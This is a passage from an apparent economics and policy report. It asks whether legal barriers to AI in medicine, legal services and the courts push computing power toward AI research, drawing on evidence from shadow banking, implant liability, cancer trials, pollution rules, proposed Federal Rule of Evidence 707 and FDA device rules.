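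Several facts together make a strong case that the capital saving was a motive. Banks with less equity relative to their assets issued more conduit debt with liquidity guarantees, which saved capital, but they did not issue more of the conduit debt that saved no capital. The market stopped growing in 2001, when regulators considered raising capital requirements after the energy company Enron collapsed, and grew again after they decided in 2004 against a large increase. Banks from Spain and Portugal, where regulators did not allow the saving, sponsored no conduits, though two countries are a small sample.

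On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest conduits paid on overnight debt rose from 10 to 150 basis points, and by December their outstanding debt had fallen to $833 billion. Yet outside investors lost very little. Only 2.5% of the debt had defaulted by the end of 2008, and investors with liquidity guarantees got all their money back. The sponsoring banks took most of the losses, which Acharya and colleagues estimate at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5 to 15% of their value. The banks still bore the risk, which had become concentrated where supervisors required almost no capital against it.

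A doctor who consults a general chatbot and signs off on its answer is in a somewhat similar position. The tool is outside the rules for medical products, but the doctor and the hospital may still have to pay if the patient is harmed. Patients who act on a chatbot's answer at home have no such guarantor and may bear the loss themselves.

Risk also returned to banks less directly after US regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans in 2013. Leveraged loans go to companies with credit ratings below investment grade, which often already have large debts. The guidance set out how much debt was acceptable and, by Seru's account, kept banks such as JPMorgan out of the riskiest deals. New leveraged loans still rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2017, to a record $1.03 trillion, and by then four nonbank firms together held more than a tenth of the market.

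Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that nonbanks lent more after the guidance and also borrowed more from banks. Suppose a bank would once have lent $100 million to a company deep in debt. Now it lends $80 million to an investment fund, which adds $20 million from its own investors and makes the same loan. If the company fails, the fund's investors lose their $20 million before the bank loses anything, so the bank is safer than before, but less safe than if it had left the business. Its supervisor also now sees a loan to a fund instead of a loan to an indebted company. Nonbanks may have used some of the extra borrowing for other things, so it isn't an exact measure of how much risk returned to the banks.

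Two of the regulators, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, withdrew the guidance in December 2025. PYMNTS's *OCC Rule Shift Raises Leveraged Lending Risk for Banks and Nonbanks* reports that they acknowledged it had pushed a significant volume of leveraged lending out of the banking system. The research points in the same direction, which matters because an agency that is dropping a rule has an incentive to emphasize the harm it did. Federal Reserve Governor Bowman has argued more generally that when rules are too burdensome for the risk involved, banks curtail the activity and nonbanks step in, according to the law firm White & Case's *Migration of corporate lending from banks to private credit*.

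Nonbank lending has continued to grow worldwide, as the Structured Finance Association's *FSOC Report Shows Massive Growth in Global Nonbank Sector in 2024* (2025) noted. Much of the official concern is now about private credit, in which investment funds rather than banks lend to companies. The European Union's financial supervisors named it a key vulnerability in autumn 2026, according to the European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026). In October, Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026) reported that the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from many countries, had also listed private credit among current risks.

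Banks remain closely tied to these lenders. European banks disclosed €120 billion of exposure to private credit for the first quarter of 2026, with Deutsche Bank and Barclays reporting the most (Walker, 2026, *European banks disclose €120bn of private credit exposure*). That figure measures the banks' exposure, not the size of the private credit market, and gaps in the reporting make banks hard to compare. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes a related danger, that investors with large debts who had to sell assets quickly in a crisis could pass the stress back to the banks that finance them.

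### What made lending move, and whether AI is similar

Lending moved to shadow banks when borrowers still wanted loans and could get a close substitute outside the banks, when the rules applied to a type of firm rather than to lending itself, and when someone other than depositors would fund the new lenders. The use of general chatbots for patients' questions fits these conditions fairly well. Automated AI research either doesn't meet them or meets them in a way unrelated to hospitals.

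A shadow bank's mortgage is a very close substitute for a bank's, because the money buys the same house. Jumbo loans show that substitution stops quickly when the outside provider lacks something necessary. Shadow banks lack deposits, just as chatbots lack the legal authority to treat patients. When no outside provider can supply what is missing, patients may go without care, as many would-be jumbo borrowers went without loans in 2009. AI research cannot substitute for medical care at all, because a training run does not give a patient a diagnosis.

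It matters whether a rule covers a type of firm or an activity. Banking law singles out firms that take deposits, so a company that makes the same mortgage without taking deposits avoids much of it. Spain and Portugal closed one such gap by requiring banks to hold as much capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on their own balance sheets, so moving them saved no capital. Health law has both kinds of rule. A hospital's duty to check its AI tools doesn't cover a patient using a chatbot at home, but the ban on prescribing without a license applies to everyone, including the company that made the chatbot.

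When regulators burden banks, the mortgage companies that compete with them gain an advantage. A laboratory that trains AI models gains no such advantage from burdens on medical AI, because it was not competing with hospitals for patients. AI research was already outside medical law before any such burdens were imposed, and it remains so.

Outside funding made it possible for lending to move to shadow banks, and lending could move back if that funding dried up or became more expensive. Buchak and colleagues estimate that if financing loans through the government-sponsored enterprises cost one percentage point more, shadow banks would lend $600 billion less and banks $106 billion more. The conduits lost more than a third of their funding in less than five months. Similarly, an AI company can answer a patient's question for free as long as its investors and paying customers cover the cost.

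AI laboratories also raise a great deal of outside money, but their investors, unlike mortgage buyers, have a reason to care about barriers because of the revenue effect. A mortgage buyer wants the borrower to repay and has little reason to care whether a bank made the loan. When the rule led banks to withdraw, other lenders could make and sell more mortgages. In AI, barriers take away some of the laboratories' own business.

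That effect might take time to appear. The Bank of England describes the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that AI firms keep taking on debt and that circular financing makes real demand hard to gauge. If investors can't tell how much customers want AI, they may be slow to notice that a barrier has reduced sales, and may then leave all at once, as the conduits' lenders did.

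The last condition, that demand persists, is the easiest to check. A family that a bank turns away still wants a house, and a patient whose clinic has no AI still wants a rash treated, so they go to an outside provider. Laboratories' demand for computing power also persists, but it would exist even if hospitals could buy all the AI they wanted.

The banks' own response to the rules is a better guide to where blocked resources go. When capital ran short, they kept making mortgages and sold more of them, rather than moving their loan officers and branches into a distant business. Similarly, a company that can no longer sell an AI for diagnosis may offer hospitals one that writes letters or handles bills, which would use some of the same chips and many of the same staff. Frontier research is much further from its existing business. The comparison is far from exact, because chips can be moved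 to a distant use more easily than loan officers can, but it suggests looking for blocked resources in neighboring products first.

Researchers could repeat the county comparison for patients by checking whether health questions to chatbots rose faster in a state that restricted medical AI than in a neighboring state that did not. They could also compare questions that a chatbot can fully answer with those that end in a prescription, much as Buchak and colleagues compared loans on either side of the conforming limit. The same method would fail for AI research because computing power, unlike mortgage lending, is not tied to a local market. A chip that a hospital in one state no longer needs can train a model for a laboratory anywhere in the country. Research would then speed up equally in both states, and the measured difference would be zero even if the restriction had moved a great deal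 of computing power to AI research.

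## Evidence from liability, drug approval and pollution rules

When shadow banks took over mortgage lending that banks had stopped doing, the activity stayed in the same field. The strong claim requires a barrier in one field to increase research in another, so studies that measure research test it best. Economists have measured research after lawsuits over medical devices and under the approval rules for cancer drugs. Others have followed factories facing new pollution rules, which shows how far a business will go to escape a barrier.

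In each case the barrier might have shrunk an activity, moved it to another place or redirected research to another subject. Only redirected research resembles the strong claim. Most of the studies measure a gap between two groups, which makes these outcomes hard to tell apart. Suppose companies file 100 patents a year on heart valves and 100 on scanners, and then lawsuits over heart valves open a gap of 20 between them. If companies dropped 20 valve projects and started nothing else, the counts would be 80 and 100, and total research would fall by a tenth. If they instead switched 10 projects from valves to scanners, the counts would be 90 and 110, and total research would not change.

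### Implant makers that lost their suppliers

Vitek was the leading US maker of jaw implants in the 1980s. Surgeons began to find that its implants broke up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the plastic. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the business. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants.

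DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. About 60% of suppliers in an industry survey were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Makers of pacemakers and heart valves had no role in the failed jaw implants, but they bought from the same suppliers.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured what this did to research by counting US patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They compared implants with other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants because patients' fear of those products could have reduced research on them anyway. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew.

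Patenting by US implant makers fell sharply relative to patenting by foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. Both groups sold implants to American patients and could be sued by them, so the difference suggests that the loss of suppliers caused much of the decline.

Galasso and Luo also checked whether companies had switched their research from implants to other devices. They repeated the comparison without the patent owners active in both implants and other devices, who were 7% of all owners but held about 30% of the patents. The fall in implant patenting was only slightly smaller, and they calculate that companies switching to other devices explains at most 17% of it. The test can't rule out movement to more distant fields, because it would miss an engineer who left an implant maker for a software company.

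In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers from liability if they take no part in designing or making the implant and their material is not defective. Within four or five years, implant patenting had returned to its old level relative to other devices. The law may not be the only cause, because device makers had also looked for new suppliers and offered the remaining ones better guarantees. Patenting did not rise above its old relative level to make up for the lost years, which suggests that companies had given up the missing research rather than postponed it.

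DuPont's research is the closest parallel to an AI company's, since DuPont sold a general-purpose material to many industries and left one of them because of liability. Galasso and Luo found no fall in patenting on the affected plastics, either by DuPont or overall. They explain this with a model in which a supplier serves a risky market and other markets that are together *θ* times as large. Its profit is (1 + *θ*)/4 if it serves them all and *θ*/4 if it leaves the risky one, so leaving costs it 1/(1 + *θ*) of its profit. If the other markets are 19 times as large, it loses 5%. It still develops a new material whenever the remaining profit covers the cost, so it drops only the projects that were barely worthwhile.

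The revenue effect in this model is small because the risky market is small. The model leaves out input diversion, since the supplier cannot do more research after leaving a market. The data show no clear increase in research on the plastics either, but any increase would probably have been too small to detect. Implants brought plastics suppliers about 0.005% as much revenue as their other customers did, so leaving that market freed very few resources. An AI company that stopped serving hospitals, law firms and banks might free a much larger share of its resources.

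Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where large suppliers may withdraw from risky uses. The danger is greatest when many of a supplier's customers are small firms that would go bankrupt before paying damages, because injured people then have a reason to sue the supplier. A start-up that builds a diagnostic tool on another company's AI model could be in the same position as the implant makers. The model's developer might lose a few percent of its income if it barred medical uses to avoid lawsuits, but the start-up would no longer have a product.

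### When liability encourages research

DuPont's legal costs were thousands of times what it had earned from the implants. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that liability costs reduce product innovation only when they are very high, and increase it when they are low to moderate. At the average level among the manufacturers studied, liability costs raised research spending relative to company size by 15%. Liability affected research on products more than research on production methods, as we would expect if companies were trying to make safer products.

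The data compare different firms over a few years in the 1980s, so some of the link may reflect reverse causation. A company that launches many new products may pay more for liability insurance because its products are new.

Changes in state law give better evidence about cause. Many US states have capped the damages that courts can award for pain and suffering, which reduces what a doctor stands to lose from a malpractice suit. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that patenting of medical instruments was about 14% lower under the caps, the opposite of what we would expect if liability held back research. Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make accidents less likely, and that a cap weakens this demand. The effect was strongest in fields such as surgery and orthopedics, where patients sue most often, and small in dentistry. Patents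 on non-medical measuring instruments did not change.

Liability can shift research towards safety within the same field. Hospitals that worry about lawsuits might pay more for an AI system that catches prescribing errors, and the engineers who build it would stay in medicine. This work does not help AI laboratories and may compete with them for staff.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied what happens once patients sue, following 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Cases lasted about seven years on average, and while they lasted, the companies being sued were about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product in the category concerned. Other companies in that category were also less likely to seek approval, but the effect was smaller. The decline did not spread to other categories, even technologically similar ones, and it ended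 soon after the litigation did. Devices that companies introduced during or after the litigation were safer than earlier ones.

The companies' patenting did not slow, so they kept inventing while bringing fewer products to market. The weak claim predicts the same pattern for AI, in which friction widens the gap between the laboratory and the clinic but does not add to research.

### Cancer research that avoids long trials

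The closest precedent for the strong claim is the approval of cancer drugs. US regulators usually want evidence that a new drug helps patients live longer. Patients with early-stage cancer tend to survive for years whether or not they take the drug, so researchers must wait much longer to see a difference than in advanced cancer. A company paid for a three-year trial in advanced prostate cancer, while the government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in early prostate cancer.

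Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, give two reasons why a company might avoid the longer trial. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file when they discover a compound, long before they can sell it. Ignoring partial patent extensions, a drug that spends three years in trials has at most 17 years of protected sales, while one that spends 18 years has at most two. Companies may also give distant profits too little weight.

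The researchers counted cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 and matched them to the survival rates of eligible patients. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10% of whom live for five years. Only about 6,000 trials enrolled patients with localized cancer, about 70% of whom live that long. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a 10-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with about 9% fewer trials.

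Budish and colleagues used leukemias and lymphomas to test whether early-stage cancers have fewer trials simply because scientists have fewer promising ideas for treating them. For these blood cancers, regulators accept blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works. Researchers don't have to wait for survival data, so trials can be short even when patients live for many years. Among blood cancers, those with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. As a group, blood cancers had roughly 60 to 110% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, depending on how the researchers adjusted for market size.

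Blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials where patients die quickly and trials are short anyway. If blood cancers attracted more research because they were easier to study, they should have had more trials at every survival rate. This is good evidence that the length of trials, rather than the science, keeps companies away from early-stage cancer.

A government that wanted the most benefit for its money would also prefer quick results, other things being equal, so Budish and colleagues compared publicly and privately funded trials. When survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9% fewer public trials but about 13% fewer private ones. Almost all trials that lasted more than 20 years and named a sponsor were publicly funded. Prevention drugs need some of the longest trials, and regulators had approved only six. Each approval relied either on a quicker measure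 than regulators would normally require or on a publicly funded trial.

The researchers estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of longer delays. They value those years at $89 billion, with a statistical uncertainty range of $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate covers everything patients would have gained from faster trials, so it does not measure how much research moved.

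The study may not show that research moved at all. Long trials changed the mix of cancer research, but that can happen if companies drop early-stage projects and don't replace them. If companies had moved the money to late-stage non-blood cancers, those cancers might have had more trials than late-stage blood cancers, but the two had about the same number. This is a weak test, because companies could also have spent the money on late-stage blood cancers or on heart disease. Budish and colleagues estimate that each additional year of delay reduces research investment by 7 to 23%, but the estimate does not show where that money went.

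An AI company faces a similar choice between a medical product that must wait for approval and a coding agent that it can sell today. Automated AI research may benefit the company even sooner, because it can use a better research tool as soon as the tool works. The incentive that Budish and colleagues describe would therefore favor AI research over medical AI. But they could not separate the effect of patents from that of impatience, so it is hard to predict how strong the incentive would be. If patents explain most of what they found, the effect should be weaker in AI, where companies can profit from a model without patenting it.

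The shift is also much smaller in the cancer case, because a company that chooses to run trials on late-stage patients can use many of the same scientists and hospitals, and sometimes the same drug.

### Factories and clean air rules

Pollution rules give a company a reason to make the same product somewhere else. Under the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments, when a US county fails the national air quality standard for a pollutant, its state must impose strict controls on the factories there that emit it. Companies in the same industry therefore faced different rules depending on where their factories were, and the list of failing counties changed from year to year.

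Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, used these differences to study multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that regulated ones increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. An earlier version, *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2006), reports that the extra foreign assets came to about 0.6% of multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. This percentage is much smaller because the companies owned far more at home. A company with $1,000 of polluting assets in the United States would have had about $113 abroad, and the rules would have added $6 to that.

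The companies mostly expanded in countries where they already operated. Hanna found no sign that regulation led them to make their first investment abroad or to enter more countries. Large companies accounted for most of the increase. Output grew more than assets, which suggests they used their existing foreign factories more fully. They did not favor developing countries, although those countries tend to have weaker environmental rules.

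Hanna's figures probably understate how much companies would do to avoid a nationwide rule. A company could escape the controls by moving to a cleaner US county, and a measure of foreign assets doesn't count such moves. But her sample contains only companies that operated abroad at some point in those years. A small manufacturer with no foreign business would be less likely to move production overseas, so the results overstate how strongly an average company would respond.

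Other researchers have found little relocation. Hanna reports that Eskeland and Harrison (1997) tested whether pollution costs could explain which American industries invested abroad, and found little evidence that foreign investors in Mexico, Venezuela, Morocco and Côte d'Ivoire were concentrated in dirty industries. The disagreement may come partly from comparing whole industries. Those with the highest pollution costs also tend to be the hardest to move, so comparing industries can miss companies that do respond. Hanna compared companies within an industry and followed each one over time.

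Studies of where companies build factories inside the United States have changed in a similar way. Early work found that environmental rules mattered little, according to *Location Decisions of U.S. Polluting Plants* (2014), a review on the US Environmental Protection Agency's website. Later researchers followed the same places over several years and found that differences in rules between states and counties do matter. But better data do not always produce a larger estimate. Hanna's fell by more than half once she compared each company with its own past, because the kinds of companies that faced more regulation already tended to own more abroad.

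The clean air case is an example of regulatory arbitrage. A barrier can move an activity to a distant place without changing the business, as when a company expands its foreign paper mill and continues to make paper.

### How much moves, and how far

Barriers moved activity in most of these cases, but usually only part of it, and usually not far. Multinationals expanded factories they already owned. Malpractice liability shifted inventors towards safer devices for the same doctors. Cancer research may have shifted from one stage of the disease to another. None of the studies found a company that responded to a barrier by moving resources into a distant field, though most did not look for one.

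Only the implant study puts a limit on how much research companies switched to something else. In the invented example that introduced the strong claim's four links, half of the blocked computing power was put to another use, and AI research gained 1.7% of the world's computing power. If only 17% were put to another use, as in the highest estimate for implants, AI research would gain less than 0.6%. Chips are easier to reassign than people who design heart valves, so 17% may well be too low for computing power. It is more plausible for engineers who specialize in medical products.

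Many of the responses were also slow. Malpractice caps took about five years to have most of their effect on patenting, and implant research took four or five years to recover after Congress acted. An AI company can reassign its chips much faster. If engineers and investors respond to barriers in AI as slowly as they did in medical devices, AI labs may replace their models several times before the extra people and money arrive.

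These methods don't work for a general-purpose technology, and neither does a comparison between counties, because the barrier affects every comparison group. Scanners could serve as a comparison group for implants because few companies worked on both. But AI research, customer service and video games all run on similar chips. If a ban on medical AI made chips cheaper, all three could expand, and a comparison between them might not show the ban's effect.

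The studies also measure how many resources moved, which is a poor guide to the consequences if the resources go to automated AI research. A better AI model can help build its successor, so a small amount of extra computing power might have effects that grow over time. Those effects might equally fade if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Evidence from plastics, cancer drugs and paper mills can't show which is more likely, because none of these helps to develop its own successor.

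## What the law requires of AI in medicine, legal services and the courts

The strong claim depends on laws actually holding AI back, because otherwise they free no chips or engineers. A law can forbid an AI system from doing a task, allow it if a licensed person approves the result, or leave the choice of tool open and determine who is liable when the tool fails.

Bans, approval requirements and liability rules have different effects on the demand for computing power. A ban leaves chips idle or free for other work. If a doctor must approve each prescription, the model still does the same computing for each one, and chips become free only if the doctor's time makes the service so expensive that fewer patients use it. A liability rule could raise or lower the demand for computing, since a company may withdraw, buy insurance or build a safer product.

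### AI evidence and proposed Rule 707

American courts can admit AI evidence. Suppose a patient sues a doctor over a missed tumor, and her lawyer has a report in which an AI system finds the tumor on the original scan. If a radiologist relies on the report and testifies, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies if the lawyer instead submits the printout alone, or calls a technician who ran the system but does not know how it works. A party with a weak AI system might therefore do better without an expert.

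In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the evidence rules for federal courts, recommended publishing a new Rule 707 to close this gap. A party offering machine output without an expert would have to meet the same four requirements if the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted simple instruments such as thermometers. The committee voted 8–1 for publication, with the Justice Department opposed, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Standing Committee, which reviews proposals from all the federal rules committees, approved publication in June, and the public could comment from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026.

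The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, warned that courts might have to apply the stricter test to surveillance footage and location data, which they now admit routinely. Some critics said poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts they would need. Others feared the rule would encourage parties to use AI without an expert, by showing them how to get its output admitted.

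People also disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative, said parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and judges could already demand an expert if they did. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said defenders were already seeing such evidence. She thought a court should test an AI tool that infers relationships from the messages on a phone, but she was not worried about software that only copies the phone's contents. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out that under the present rules a judge could admit an AI tool's inferences through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

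On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. Its members preferred a rewritten draft that covered "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general and required advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

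The new draft would have been hard for modern AI to satisfy. Its explanatory note advises courts, in most cases, to reject the output of a system that nobody can explain. A party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. Even the developers of large AI models cannot fully explain individual answers, so parties using those models would have relied heavily on such studies.

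The changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment, but the Advisory Committee chose to consult technical experts and practicing lawyers first. Its report to the Standing Committee's June 3–4 meeting listed Rule 707 for information only, not for a decision. According to Proskauer's timeline, the Standing Committee sent the rule back at that meeting, but the Advisory Committee had already decided in May to consult further.

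The Advisory Committee scheduled its next meeting for October 15 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. The conference there was to consider whether the rule was necessary and how to word it. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that lobbies on civil court rules, urged members to ask how anyone can challenge AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI.

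The Standing Committee meets again on January 5, 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. New federal rules normally take effect on December 1, so the earliest date would be December 2029.

### What governs AI evidence in the meantime

Rule 702 still applies when an expert relies on AI. Without an expert, a party must show under Rule 901(b)(9) that a process or system "produces an accurate result". The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find this, whereas Rule 702 requires the judge to be persuaded. Another rule lets a party prove by written certificate that computer output is genuine, though the other side can still object that it is unreliable. A law review essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, discusses one professor's call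 to abolish that rule.

The law firm Baker Botts reports that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, plans no standing orders on AI and will keep deciding case by case, although lawyers who cite nonexistent cases should expect sanctions. By contrast, Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on AI evidence and deepfakes and expected to have a text in November.

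The American committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). A party claiming that AI fabricated a video would first have to offer evidence. The party relying on the video would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee has not proposed this rule either. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 respondents had encountered a deepfake challenge. The rule would add friction to trials, but mostly for parties who say their evidence was not made by AI.

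The history of Rule 707 is therefore weak evidence that courts hold AI back. The rule would have added a barrier to admitting AI output without an expert witness, and its failure leaves that output easier to admit. Uncertainty can still deter lawyers, and Proskauer advises them to prepare material on validation and explainability whatever happens to the rule. Even a complete ban on AI evidence would free very little computing power, because few lawsuits reach trial and analyzing a scan or a phone takes little computing.

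### Who may give legal advice

Rules on the unauthorized practice of law come closer to a ban. In the United States, they make it illegal, and in some states a felony, for anyone without a law license to apply legal knowledge to a particular person's circumstances. An AI tool can explain what a debt collection lawsuit is, but its supplier takes a legal risk if the tool tells a particular defendant how to answer one. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) lists these rules among the main reasons why better AI may not make legal help cheaper.

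Even helping someone fill in a form can raise the question of unauthorized legal practice. More than 70% of Americans sued over debts lose by default because they never respond. New York lets defendants respond by ticking boxes on a form, but some of the boxes are hard for a layperson to understand, such as one that refers to "laches", the defense that the other side waited too long to sue. A nonprofit called Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in the form, and asked a federal court to declare that the First Amendment protected this advice. The judge agreed, but an appeals court threw out the order because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. If trained volunteers need a court's protection to explain a form, a nonprofit that wanted to offer a chatbot for the same purpose would have good reason to hesitate.

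LegalZoom, a company that automates routine legal documents, has faced lawsuits over unauthorized practice of law since at least 2011. It compensated customers in Missouri and changed its business there, and later accepted conditions in North Carolina. A New Jersey customer filed a new class action in 2024. The company has stayed in business throughout, so the rules seem partly to make automated legal help more expensive to provide, with a risk of prohibition that is hard to predict.

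Courts have not settled whether the rules cover AI at all. The New York bar has warned that chatbots "hover on the line" of unauthorized practice. Some legal researchers argue that an AI system is not a person who can exercise legal judgment, or that it only provides information, like a printed guide. Until courts decide, suppliers of specialized tools bear the most risk because they advertise legal help. Meanwhile, someone facing a debt claim can ask a general chatbot the same question, an example of same-service leakage.

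The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers may use generative AI if they understand its limits, protect clients' confidences and check its work. In federal civil cases, a lawyer, or a party without one, must sign each filing, and judges can punish a signer who relies on invented cases. Law firms can therefore use AI if a lawyer takes responsibility for the work, but the law may effectively ban companies from using it to advise the public without a lawyer.

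### Who may own a law firm

Most states also restrict who may share in legal fees, so in practice lawyers must own and finance their own firms. An AI company can sell software to a law firm, but it usually can't buy the firm, redesign it around the software and keep the profits. The rule restricts the funding and business models that could put AI to use, although it doesn't mention AI or limit what AI may do.

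The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that ownership rules make small law firms very inefficient, and Curl and colleagues build on her argument. A 2017 survey by Clio, a legal software company, found that lawyers averaged only 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day and were paid for only 1.6 of them. They spent much of the remaining time finding clients, doing administrative work and collecting payments. Clients paid $260 an hour, but lawyers effectively received $25 to $40. Hadfield argues that large companies with shared billing, marketing and customer service could provide the same help for $30 to $50 an hour.

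The same figures suggest that AI could help lawyers do more paid work despite the barrier. It can find clients, answer emails and chase payments without practicing law, and a firm can use it without having outside investors as owners. If it gave a lawyer one more paid hour a day, paid hours would rise from 1.6 to 2.6, or by more than 60%.

Some places have loosened both kinds of rule. Arizona opened law firm ownership to nonlawyers in 2021, and Utah began a program in 2020 that let approved companies try new ways of providing legal services. In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized an AI-based law firm, Garfield.Law, in 2025 to help people recover small unpaid debts. The regulator kept human solicitors accountable for what the firm does.

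### More legal work without cheaper results

Curl and colleagues also argue that AI could make each legal task cheaper without making it cheaper to win a case. The outcome of a lawsuit often depends on whether your lawyers are better than the other side's. Suppose a motion costs $10,000 to prepare and AI halves the cost. If each side then files two motions instead of one, both spend as much as before and neither gains an advantage. Lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to limit the extra filings.

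Curl and colleagues draw their historical evidence from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Searchable files should have made discovery cheaper, but they also gave lawyers far more documents to request and far more among which to hide unfavorable facts. A trade association of defense lawyers estimated that parties produced more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial. Large companies reported that their average litigation costs nearly doubled between 2000 and 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show that digitization caused the increase. The argument also does not apply to work without an opponent, such as estate planning.

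This legal arms race keeps prices high, but it is not a barrier to using AI. In the example of the two motions, AI use rises because each side needs the tool to keep up with the other. This counts against the strong claim, which requires regulated sectors to use less AI, because the arms race gives law firms a reason to buy more of the computing power that laboratories want.

A third bottleneck, human involvement, can limit the total use of AI. Judges have to read what lawyers file, and clients have to understand the contracts they sign. If AI floods the courts with motions, judges will either take longer to decide them or delegate more to their assistants. At some point a lawyer gains nothing from another AI-written brief because nobody has time to read it. Repealing the rules on unauthorized practice would not remove this limit, because it comes from the number of judges and hours in the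 day.

### Medical software

In medicine, the law mostly requires that AI be approved and that a professional be involved. US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Makers can bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, while the riskiest devices need stronger clinical evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized more than a thousand devices that use AI, many of which read medical images. The approval requirement therefore delays medical AI and adds to its cost, but does not prohibit it.

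Makers of AI devices want to keep improving them, which raises a difficulty that older devices did not. A company that retrained its model every month could not seek a new authorization each time. In 2022 Congress partly addressed this by letting the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without seeking authorization again, but replacing the model with a much more capable one would probably fall outside the plan.

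Some software that helps doctors make decisions needs no authorization. To qualify for this exemption under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software must support a health professional rather than a patient, and must not analyze medical images or signals. It must also let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them. A program that suggests possible causes of a patient's symptoms and shows its reasons can qualify, unless it analyzes an image such as a photograph of a rash.

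The exemption gives companies a reason to keep a doctor in the process and to avoid the most autonomous uses of AI, even where those might help patients more. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance, saying it would generally not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The agency had previously expected such software to offer several options.

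A general chatbot is outside much of this system because a product's legal status depends on the use its maker intends. A company that sells a chatbot as an all-purpose assistant and makes no medical claims can argue that the chatbot is not a medical device, even though many people ask it about their symptoms. That is harder to argue for a start-up that sells the same underlying model as a symptom checker. Whether a product is regulated therefore depends partly on how it is advertised, which encourages medical use to shift from the specialized product to the general one.

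Malpractice law lets doctors choose their tools but holds them responsible for careless use. A doctor who follows a bad AI recommendation can be liable if a competent doctor would have noticed the mistake. The safest legal course is often to use AI to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway, which wastes much of its value in unusual cases. But if most doctors come to use a tool that catches dangerous drug combinations, a patient could argue that a doctor who ignored it was negligent. Malpractice law would then increase the use of AI, much as fear of lawsuits appears to have increased demand for safer medical instruments.

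### Therapy and prescriptions

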